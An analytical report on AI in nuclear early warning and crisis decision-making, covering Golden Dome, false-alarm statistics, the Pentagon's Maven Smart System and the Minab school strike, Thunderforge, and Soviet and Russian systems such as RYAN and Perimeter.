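Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the American homeland, could also bring AI into nuclear warning, although using AI to guide interceptors is not itself nuclear warning. According to Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability*, missile defences, tracking satellites and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to deal with fast, manoeuvring missiles. The command has signed agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with contractors including SciTec for interceptors in orbit, and plans a first demonstration in 2028.

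The tracking satellites are a more likely route. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reports that a new low-orbit constellation will be part of Golden Dome, and Space Operations Command says FORGE will also support low-orbit satellites. If these are the same satellites, their data will reach both the warning squadron and the interceptors. The timing is uncertain. In *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), GAO, Congress's auditor, urged the agency building the constellation to be more realistic about delivery risks. No known public document describes AI built for Golden Dome that would produce nuclear warnings.

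### Would a better classifier have stopped the old false alarms?

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the bomber and missile headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and the alert ended within minutes. A better classifier at the sensors would have made no difference because the sensors were working properly, and a classifier further along the system would have received data designed to look like a Soviet attack.

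The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a faulty chip in a communications device at NORAD. The device's messages normally reported zero incoming missiles, but the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors again showed no attack. The same fault caused another alarm three days later. A routine check for corrupted messages, which engineers had known how to write for decades, would have caught the error, so machine learning would have been the wrong remedy here too.

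The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 is a better case for AI. A new satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States, but the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. A program trained on enough examples of such reflections might have avoided this classification error. But the system was new and the alignment of sun, cloud and satellite was unusual, so the examples might not have existed. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false partly because he expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, which he could not have learned from the infrared data. Agahi argues more generally that AI may be good at detecting launches and still lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat.

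### Why a second sensor is worth more than a better one

An alarm from a very accurate warning system can still be very unlikely to be real. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a system records 10,000 events a year that might be missiles and wrongly raises an alarm for 1 in 10,000 of them. It detects 99.9% of real attacks, and the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000.

- Expected false alarms per year: 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1
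- Expected true alarms per year: 1/1,000 × 0.999 = 0.000999
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.000999 ÷ (1 + 0.000999), or about 0.1%

So 999 alarms in 1,000 are false, because attacks are so much rarer than chances to make a mistake. (The real number of events is higher. Sodders's figure comes to 78,000 a year, though crews dismiss nearly all of them early on.)

In the next case, a second sensor of the same quality makes errors independently of the first, and operators act only when both raise an alarm.

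- Expected false double alarms per year: 10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.0001
- Expected true double alarms per year: 1/1,000 × 0.999 × 0.999 = about 0.000998
- Share of double alarms that are real: 0.000998 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.000998), or about 91%

The price is a slightly higher chance of missing an attack, about 2 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Better software on a single sensor achieves far less than a second source and can't replace one. If a filter removed 80% of the false alarms and no real ones, the share of alarms that are real would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. Applying Northrop's 80% figure to alarms is generous, because it refers to tracks on an operator's screen. Such a filter could still be worth having, since tired crews make mistakes.

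The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. In a week of severe crisis with about 190 sensor events and a 1% chance of attack, an alarm from a single sensor would be real about a third of the time, even though the sensor itself hadn't changed. The 1% has to come from somebody's judgement of the crisis. An AI system that combined intelligence reports with sensor data would also be estimating that chance, whether or not its users noticed.

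### What happens if one AI layer reads both sensors

The jump to 91% depends on the two sensors making unrelated mistakes. In the example, when the first sensor raises a false alarm, the second also raises one only 1 time in 10,000. The table shows how the result changes if shared software causes the sensors to make mistakes together more often, with everything else unchanged.

| How often the second sensor repeats the first one's false alarm | Expected false double alarms | Share of double alarms that are real |
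|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10,000 (independent) | 1 in 10,000 years | 91% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 years | 50% |
| 1 time in 100 | 1 in 100 years | 9% |
| 1 time in 10 | 1 in 10 years | 1% |
| Every time | 1 a year | 0.1% |

If the second sensor repeats just one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms, an alarm from both is probably false, but the officer looking at the screen still sees two sensors in agreement.

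An AI layer that fuses both feeds could create this overlap in several ways. A single model might process both kinds of data with the same gap in its training, such as a type of rocket it has never seen. It might also use the satellite track to decide where to look in the radar data and accept a weaker echo there than elsewhere. A false alarm from the satellite could then help produce the radar detection that seems to confirm it. An intruder who tampered with the layer could corrupt both channels at once.

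The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were failures of this kind, though no AI was involved. The satellites and radars were independent and gave correct reports, but the shared equipment that carried or displayed those reports was faulty. People ended both alerts by checking the separate sensors. A fusion engine would sit in much the same place as that shared equipment, and if crews came to rely on its combined picture, they might be slower or less able to make that check.

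None of the known American projects has clearly crossed this line. FORGE combines data from different satellites, but they are all infrared, so the radars remain a separate check. However, Firefly Aerospace (2026), which now owns SciTec, announced in August that SciTec had won a $93.7 million agreement to design a common architecture for upgrading ground-based radars. The announcement includes nothing about the radars using AI or sharing code with FORGE. But if the same engineers reuse components in both systems, the satellites and radars could share bugs despite working on different physical principles.

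The Defense Innovation Unit's engine would be a shared layer by design. It could still be safe to use if each sensor kept its own processing and its own line to the warning crew, with the fused picture as an additional assessment. The required record of where each alert's data came from would help an analyst check whether two sensors had detected the same missile. That check takes time and works only if the analyst can reach the original readings without going through the AI.

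## The United States: the Pentagon's general-purpose AI tools

The US military's clearest use of AI is in tools designed for conventional war. The main one, Maven Smart System, helped American forces strike thousands of targets in Iran in 2026. In a standoff with Russia or China, the staffs of the commands involved would very probably be using it. But there is no public evidence that anyone has used it in a nuclear crisis or to plan a nuclear strike, and it is more useful for finding targets than for assessing how an opponent would react to losing them.

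### How Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over soon afterwards. Maven Smart System is the software platform that grew out of the project. The fullest public description of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper draws on public demonstrations and Palantir's unpublished documentation.

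Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the system data from 179 sources in 2024 and has since added more. The sources used for targeting include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Computer-vision models search the images for possible targets and put a yellow box around each one, and an analyst is supposed to check the label. The results appear on a shared map that also shows friendly forces and civilian populations.

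When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. In the same program, the user can compare these options by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the attack and watch its effects. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

Maven fits into a longer process. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out the steps, following Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*:

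1. A commander asks for targeting options in a given scenario.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, and a "no strike" list of places such as schools.
3. A specialist matches the targets with available munitions.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the strikes.
5. Planning staff turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for individual units.

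Maven shortens at least some of these steps. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target.

Language models came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, onto classified networks. Published accounts differ about what Claude did. Defense One calls it an add-on that helps people operate the other parts of the system and doesn't directly recommend targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes a bigger role, in which commanders use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. The disagreement may be partly about wording, because an officer who asks a chatbot for a ranked list gets the answer through Claude, whichever component did the ranking.

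Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that analyses satellite imagery, said language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. This claim matters most for a nuclear crisis because a crisis adviser does much of the same work. But much of the public evidence for this use of language models consists of Palantir's own demonstrations and descriptions. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a more limited role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude after a dispute over terms of use, and when CSIS wrote, it was unclear which company's model would take over.

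The best public measure of Maven's speed comes from army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are old by the standards of computer vision, but no newer ones seem to be public.

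### From five commands to all of them

Palantir won a contract to supply Project Maven's AI tools to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By May 2025, Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

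STRATCOM probably has Maven, though the reporting leaves a little doubt. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) puts Maven in "every combatant command, or regional theater", which may not include STRATCOM, a combatant command without a region. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* is clearer, reporting that all the combatant commands use it to analyse intelligence and operations data. No known public document shows what STRATCOM uses Maven for, and its work on conventional strike, missile threats or jamming would be reason enough to have it.

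On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, sent a memo ordering the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, a formally approved purchase with a lasting place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. Public reports don't establish whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The memo also moved oversight of Maven to the Chief Digital and AI Office. The Pentagon renamed that office the "Super Intelligence Office" in November without changing its programmes, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for managing battles.

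### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House says they struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley credited Maven with helping to make that pace possible. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) includes Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, among the first day's targets.

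Albergotti reports that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites came from lists that people had compiled over decades. The 13,000 figure is therefore not a count of targets that AI discovered. On the first day, Maven probably contributed more by sorting known targets and pairing them with weapons than by finding new ones.

The pace didn't settle the war either, and nearly nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, but that the systems don't address whether more strikes bring victory. That limitation would be far more dangerous in a nuclear crisis, where leaders would most need to know what the other side will do next. The Iran war offers little evidence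 on this point, because Iran could not respond with nuclear weapons.

### What is known about AI's part in the Minab strike

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to the Iranian military base next door, but it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016.

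The main allegation about AI comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026, which cited people involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the investigation as finding that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included the site among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it didn't. If so, automation bias led them to make an error of omission.

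Other sources blamed people. Former officers and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti in March that analysts had missed changes visible in satellite images, and that AI probably would not have made the same mistake. Officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was an unlikely cause. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN in July that staff had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the warnings were embedded in the Pentagon's target-development platform. That is hard to reconcile with staff waiting for a warning that never came, unless the warnings appeared in different software or to different people.

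Palantir's reply to Bloomberg appears in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article whose title goes well beyond the reported findings. The company said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. But after the strike, it added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers have missed.

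The Pentagon has given no official account of AI's role. Its investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years, according to Egypt Independent. The report was still unpublished in late October, when David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a human had made the final decision, and Bloomberg hadn't suggested otherwise.

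Most of these accounts agree that people introduced the error years before the war, but they disagree about whether Maven made anyone less likely to catch it. Even if Bloomberg's sources are right, the software's effect is hard to isolate, because the Pentagon had reportedly cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one and nobody from it reviewed the site. The public evidence suggests that a wrong database entry can pass quickly through an AI-assisted process and appear to have been checked. It doesn't support the claim that AI mistook a school for a military base.

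### Thunderforge and AI-assisted war planning

Maven began as a targeting system, but commands are also using AI at earlier stages of planning. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical experts working beside operators at Transportation Command prototyped dozens of applications during the Iran war. Stanley wants Maven to cover supply chains, force readiness, and modelling and simulation as well. He also runs GenAI.mil, a portal that gives Pentagon staff access to models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Officers could therefore use an official portal to consult a chatbot during a crisis.

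Thunderforge, a Defense Innovation Unit project, comes closer to giving strategic advice. It uses AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, to help staffs analyse missions and simulate plans. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a Breaking Defense item, describes the technology as deployed across Pacific Command and European Command. The agents can reportedly build a simulation scenario in hours instead of weeks. In a test by an unnamed research organisation, planning teams finished their mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, and the quality of their work was equal or better.

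These claims seem to come from the vendor. The 36% figure also appears in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page advertising the company's e-book for military staffs, and the Breaking Defense item promotes the same e-book. Without an official statement or a published test, it is safer to call Thunderforge a prototype in use at two commands than a fielded system. The choice of commands is still significant because Pacific Command would direct much of a war with China, and European Command would do the same against Russia.

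### How a conventional tool could shape a nuclear crisis

Military targeting software could contribute to a nuclear crisis even if it is not used for nuclear planning and Washington does not intend to threaten China's nuclear forces. In a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, for example, Pacific Command's staff might ask the software which radars and communications nodes to destroy to disable China's air defences. The software would rank the sites, officers would check that each was a legitimate military target, and aircraft would destroy them that night. If some of those sites also carried missile warnings or orders for China's nuclear forces, leaders in Beijing would have to decide whether the damage was a side effect or the start of an attack on their nuclear arsenal. They might disperse their missiles, give local commanders more freedom to launch, or consider firing before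 they lost the ability to.

Analysts call this problem entanglement, and the Iran campaign gives some idea of its possible scale. Klare cites White House figures of more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets, together over a quarter of the total. In a campaign against Russia or China, these categories would be the most likely to include equipment that also serves nuclear forces. The killing of Khamenei is an even more serious precedent, because a strike on the leader of a nuclear-armed state could kill the person who holds launch authority, and the leader's subordinates might read it as the first move in a nuclear war.

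The search for mobile missiles is another way these tools could affect a nuclear crisis. If the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, mobile launchers are an obvious thing to look for, and some may carry nuclear warheads. The 2024 accuracy figures suggest that Maven would have missed many well-hidden launchers. But Geist and Lohn's warning about perceived capability still applies, because a government that had watched American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days might well overestimate Maven.

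Agahi treats the Minab strike as a warning for nuclear decisions because it shows the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. A more direct parallel is the risk of mislabelling sites with a nuclear role. Planners can put such sites on a no-strike list, but the list protects only those labelled correctly. If an intelligence database still describes a bunker as an ordinary army headquarters years after it acquired a nuclear function, a faster targeting process will bring it to the top of the target list sooner.

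None of this requires AI. Planners could destroy the same radars using paper maps, and worries about entanglement are older than Maven. AI mostly adds speed, and a staff that approves hundreds of targets a day has less time to notice that one of them is unusual. Software could also make attacks safer by marking every site with a suspected nuclear role on a shared map and requiring a senior officer's approval before anyone attacked it. No public source establishes whether Maven does this. Whether AI raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on choices about data and approval rules that outsiders can't see.

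Officials' main answer is that nuclear planning is separate. Correll treated nuclear capabilities as a special case in his DefenseScoop interview, and no public evidence connects Maven with ISPAN, STRATCOM's war-planning system. This is a good answer to the claim that Maven already helps plan nuclear strikes, but it doesn't address entanglement, where the danger comes from conventional strikes and how the opponent interprets them.

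The separation could also weaken. Maven is now a core part of the Pentagon's JADC2 data-sharing effort, according to CSIS, and that effort is also meant to include nuclear command. So far, this connection is only planned. Congress's auditor found in 2025 that the Pentagon still had neither a finished network nor a framework to guide JADC2.

As far as is publicly known, the Pentagon uses Maven to support decisions only in conventional war. But Maven has replaced so many older systems that staffs might have little else to use in a nuclear crisis.

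### Evidence that would settle the question

| Open question | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Does STRATCOM use Maven for nuclear work? | A contract or budget document showing which STRATCOM offices have it, or a requirement to connect it with ISPAN |
| Could Maven suggest targets that serve an opponent's nuclear forces? | The rules for marking such sites, and records of who must approve an attack on them |
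| Do staffs use AI to predict a nuclear-armed opponent's reactions? | Reports from Pacific Command or European Command exercises, or an official evaluation of Thunderforge |
| Do people check the output properly under pressure? | The full Minab report, including how long reviewers spent on each target |

The Minab report is the most likely of these to become public. Jason Crow, a member of Congress, wrote to the defence secretary on 13 October asking for a release date, and EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections. Budget documents should also become more informative if Maven has its own programme line. The marking rules and exercise reports are much less likely to appear, because Russia and China could learn from them which of their sites American planners consider nuclear and how those planners expect the two countries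 to respond.

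## Russia: from Soviet warning computers to present claims

The Soviet KGB provides the clearest historical case of a government using a computer to judge how close it was to nuclear war. Today Russia has a system that could send a launch order after its leaders are dead, but it provides no advice. The evidence that Russia uses AI to support nuclear decisions is much weaker. A Moscow think tank asserts that it does, and the Defence Ministry has shown a general interest in AI for command, but neither has named a specific tool used for nuclear decisions.

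### The computer that scored the balance of power

The KGB called its programme RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN when the word for "surprise" was added. The fullest description of the software is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government partly declassified in 2015. The board's members relied on defectors and other intelligence sources and never examined the software itself.

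Soviet military and economic specialists developed the model in the mid-1970s, and the KGB began using it in 1979. It measured the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of military, economic and political power. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it gained decisive superiority, and they wanted a number that would show when that point was near.

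The database had 40,000 weighted elements. The Advisory Board didn't know what they were, but reported that the KGB based them on factors that Soviet analysts considered decisive in the Second World War. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves, and a KGB unit of about 200 people entered fresh data. The program fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at a score of 60, but preferred 70 as a safety margin. By 1984 the score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

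The board didn't give a formula. The simplest would be a weighted average, and an example with invented numbers shows how much the result would depend on the weights.

| Factor | Soviet level (US = 100) | Points if weights are 50%, 30%, 20% | Points if weights are 30%, 50%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 70 | 35 | 21 |
| Economic | 30 | 9 | 15 |
| Political | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Score | | 52 | 44 |

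The same country scores 52 or 44, depending on whether analysts give more weight to armies or factories. Weights based on the Second World War would probably have favoured factories, because production decided much of that war, but a surprise nuclear attack would be over before factories could produce more weapons. The score could also fall without any threatening event, for instance because the American economy grew strongly.

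A low score also could not show that Washington intended to attack, which was what the KGB needed to know. The KGB had assumed a link between superiority and attack before anyone ran the program, and the program could not test that assumption. The program may well have been right about Soviet weakness. American simulations that approximated it suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their wartime objectives required.

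### What KGB officers abroad had to report

RYAN was also the name of a worldwide search for signs of an attack, which Soviet intelligence began in 1981, according to a CIA history (1997). The KGB and the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, worked on it together until 1989. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) describes how the search was supposed to work. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, wrote the note after his staff spent several days in August 1984 with Major General Shapkin, a deputy head of the KGB's foreign arm.

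KGB headquarters drew up a list of indicators, steps the West would have to take before a surprise attack. Officers abroad didn't see the list, partly for secrecy and partly because headquarters wanted to avoid boilerplate reports. They received tasks based on it in five areas: politics, the military, the economy, civil defence and the intelligence services. They had to report every month, and immediately in certain cases. In Moscow, a new division would watch the indicators around the clock, with two people on each shift, and assess whether events amounted to a crisis.

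Shapkin understood some of the weaknesses. About a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might produce few of the listed signs. He also warned that the large number of Western military measures could mislead the watchers. The monthly reporting requirement was probably a problem too, because it gave officers a reason to find preparations for war.

American agencies may have made matters worse. The FBI told the Advisory Board that some agencies had used double agents to pass the Soviets material that could imply an American intention to strike first. If KGB analysts used it, their warning system relied partly on information that American agencies had deliberately supplied.

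It is unclear how much of this reporting reached a computer. In August 1984 the KGB was still revising its research and procurement plans to get technology that could transmit and evaluate RYAN reports in real time. Shapkin warned the East Germans that badly designed computer projects tended to go unfinished. Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, insisted that agents still mattered most.

### Did RYAN make 1983 more dangerous?

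In November 1983 NATO commanders rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The Advisory Board concluded that some Soviet leaders had genuinely feared a first strike, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and described them as "highly dependent" on the computer model. The Board had plausible reasons to think the model mattered. The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, reportedly received reports from the model once a month. Almost all of these leaders had trained as engineers, and they may have found a number more convincing than an analyst's opinion. Soviet military doctrine also held that the side that struck first would have an overwhelming advantage, so a falling score could make an early attack look prudent.

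But the board also wrote that it wasn't clear how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking, and it found no apparent connection between the model and military operational plans. The review mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score dropping below 40, but censors removed the preceding words, which might show who made the claim and how reliable it was. The only actual score in the review dates from 1984, so it doesn't show what the program was producing during Able Archer.

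Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, rejects most of this account. Using archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, he argues that RYAN was "little more than a fledgling research and development project" in 1983 and for years afterwards. He also argues that Soviet leaders never thought Able Archer was cover for an attack. He quotes Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later Soviet leader, telling Mielke in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Wolf's note supports Miles on the timing, because the KGB set up the division to lead its RYAN work only in July 1984, eight months after Able Archer.

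The two accounts may partly describe different things that shared a name. The KGB could have been calculating its score of national power since 1979 while the worldwide indicator system was still being built. That would explain much of the disagreement between the accounts, but it wouldn't show that anyone in the Politburo acted on the score.

There is better evidence that Soviet officials feared a first strike than that the computer contributed to their fear. The National Security Archive (2018) published a secret speech in which Andropov spoke of a real risk of war, along with documents showing that senior officials feared a first strike "to varying degrees". They had reasons that didn't depend on software. By Soviet calculations, the Pershing II missiles that NATO began deploying in late 1983 cut the warning time for a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The evidence doesn't support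 the analyst Steve Blank's claim, cited in a War on the Rocks article (2021), that computer models had brought the superpowers close to accidental nuclear war. It is more likely that the computer's score reinforced fears some officials already had.

RYAN's score was crisis decision support, even if the leaders ignored it. It was not AI in the modern sense, since nothing in the known descriptions suggests that the program learned its weights from data.

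### How Perimeter works

Perimeter is one of several Soviet systems for sending a launch order. It is often called the "Dead Hand", though that name strictly refers to the wider procedure around it. People cite Perimeter more often than any other Soviet system as proof that Russia has handed nuclear decisions to a machine. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs the procedure from Soviet documents, memoirs and interviews. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, thinks the basic arrangement is probably still in place.

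1. The early-warning system raises an alarm and classifies it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Officers check it.
2. The duty officer at the General Staff's command centre sets up a conference call, which probably has to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agree, they use their "nuclear suitcases" to send a preliminary command. In peacetime the system is physically incapable of carrying out a launch order, and this command makes it capable. It doesn't launch anything.
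4. The command centre waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Russian territory. The leaders can then order a launch, or decide not to.
5. If a reserve command post detects explosions and has lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff's central post, it can issue the launch order itself.
6. Perimeter's command missiles fly across the country and transmit the order directly to the surviving missiles. Those in silos then launch without any action by their crews.

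Humans clearly control the third step. How much freedom the operators have at the fifth is unknown, and experts disagree about it. Blair, a former American missile officer who studied both countries' command systems, wrote of Russia's "automatic launching" (1993). He added that the United States had a lower-technology version, in which military commanders held the authority to retaliate under similar conditions. Podvig says that Russia's system has never run in automatic mode. His best evidence is a Communist Party document from 1985, which he published in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). In the document, Oleg Belyakov, who oversaw the defence industry for the party, complained that colleagues had neglected a proposal for fully automated retaliation. Leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis and notified the adversary. His complaint suggests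 that no such system was running in 1985.

Perimeter is an automated retaliation system, not a decision-support tool, because it doesn't help leaders interpret a warning, forecast what an opponent will do or choose between options. By the time a reserve post acts, the leaders have already sent the preliminary command and are probably dead. The system can check all its conditions without AI.

If anything, the procedure reduces the need for fast advice. Leaders who are confident that retaliation would happen without them can wait for proof of an attack instead of acting on radar data. But Russia's published doctrine has moved towards launch on warning, which means firing on sensor data before any warhead has landed. The 2020 version mentions reliable data on a ballistic missile attack, and the 2024 version adds a massive launch of "air and space attack means". Podvig suspects that the wording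 may be meant to keep opponents uncertain. If he is wrong, a Russian president would have to judge an alarm within minutes, and software said to do this faster would be more tempting and more dangerous.

### The bunker in the Urals

In September 2026 three news organisations reported that Russia had expanded a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) relied on thousands of orders that the Defence Ministry placed from 2018 to 2024. The orders included more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers.

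The purchases are well documented, but the claim that the bunker was "reactivated" is probably wrong. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) cites a poster on the history of the military unit that runs the bunker. According to the poster, the bunker relayed a launch command to a real missile in February 2000, became the basis of the General Staff's reserve channel in 2004, and went on combat duty in 2017, the year before the purchases began. This looks more like a project that took 35 years to finish and was then upgraded than a dormant site that was reactivated.

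Victor Khalin, a retired major general who took part in the work after 2005, wrote that the upgraded system can operate "both in automated and in automatic mode". In Russian military usage, an automated system helps a person act, while an automatic one acts alone. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) concludes that Russia can now do without the final human decision once someone has activated the right mode. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of the Kremlin, founded the Dossier Center, one of the three organisations behind the investigation.

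Khalin had direct knowledge of the upgrade, so his statement is good evidence that the mode exists, but it doesn't show that Russia uses it. Podvig says the capability isn't entirely new, since it existed in the 1980s, and he doubts that it matters much. He argues that if an operator's job is to turn a key when a red light comes on, a wire from the light to the key would do the same thing.

An incident in his own article gives reason to doubt this. The Rocket Forces' command centre once sent out a preliminary command by mistake, and only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness. The others recognised the error. Automatic equipment would presumably have carried out the command in every division. An isolated operator deep inside a mountain would be less likely than those divisions to spot a mistake, but might still do so.

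Podvig is more worried about the first steps of the procedure, where officers assess the early-warning data and leaders decide whether to send the preliminary command. Parts of that process are already automated, and in 1983 officers there used their own judgement to dismiss the Soviet satellites' false alarm. AI that influenced this assessment would be decision support, and it would affect every later step, including whether Perimeter could act.

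### Early warning with few satellites

Russia has modernised its early-warning system, but unevenly. *Early warning*, a status page on Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, lists new Voronezh radars from Kaliningrad to Siberia, while several Soviet-era radars remain in service. The satellites are in a worse state. Russia has launched six of the current type since 2015, and reliable detection would probably take ten. In late December 2025 Podvig wrote that only one seemed to be working. Days later he thought this might have been too pessimistic, and the status page lists four as possibly operational in January 2026.

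Russia therefore mainly lacks data rather than software to analyse it. AI might extract more from a weak signal, but it can't supply the data missed when no satellite was watching a launch. If the satellites fail, Russia also loses its independent check on the radars.

The status page also lists a software upgrade at the command centre and radar of Moscow's missile defence system, with no mention of AI.

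### Russian claims about AI

The strongest claim about present use comes from an article published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank with close ties to the government. The article says that elements of AI "are already being used" to support "management decisions concerning strategic nuclear forces". The same passage warns that officers could rely on machine analysis of a military situation instead of their own.

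If the claim is true, Russia has gone further than the public evidence shows for the United States. But the claim doesn't establish that Russia has fielded a crisis adviser, because it is vague and comes from an organisation that doesn't operate the forces. "Management decisions" could mean scheduling maintenance for a missile regiment or advising the president. The article also lists logistics, technical services, missile warning and the control of nuclear weapons as areas where AI is "used or planned for use", without separating fielded systems from plans.

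Official interest in AI for military decisions is easier to document. Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, found that the Defence Ministry regarded AI as a decision-making tool and that keeping a human in the loop guided its approach to research. These findings concern the armed forces in general. *AI and nuclear command control and communications* (2024), a study of the five long-established nuclear powers, found that all of them, including Russia, saw value in AI for early threat detection and decision support. All five also endorsed human oversight, though it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it.

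The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) surveys articles by Russian military authors on early warning and the command of nuclear forces. Study notes on the survey, posted on the website Knowt, describe a strong consensus that no level of AI should exclude humans from the control of nuclear weapons. They also include an example attributed to the head of Russia's missile-warning centre. In March 2022, according to the notes, equipment detected a North Korean launch automatically and staff did the final analysis. Second-hand notes are weak evidence, but the division of labour they describe is much like the American one.

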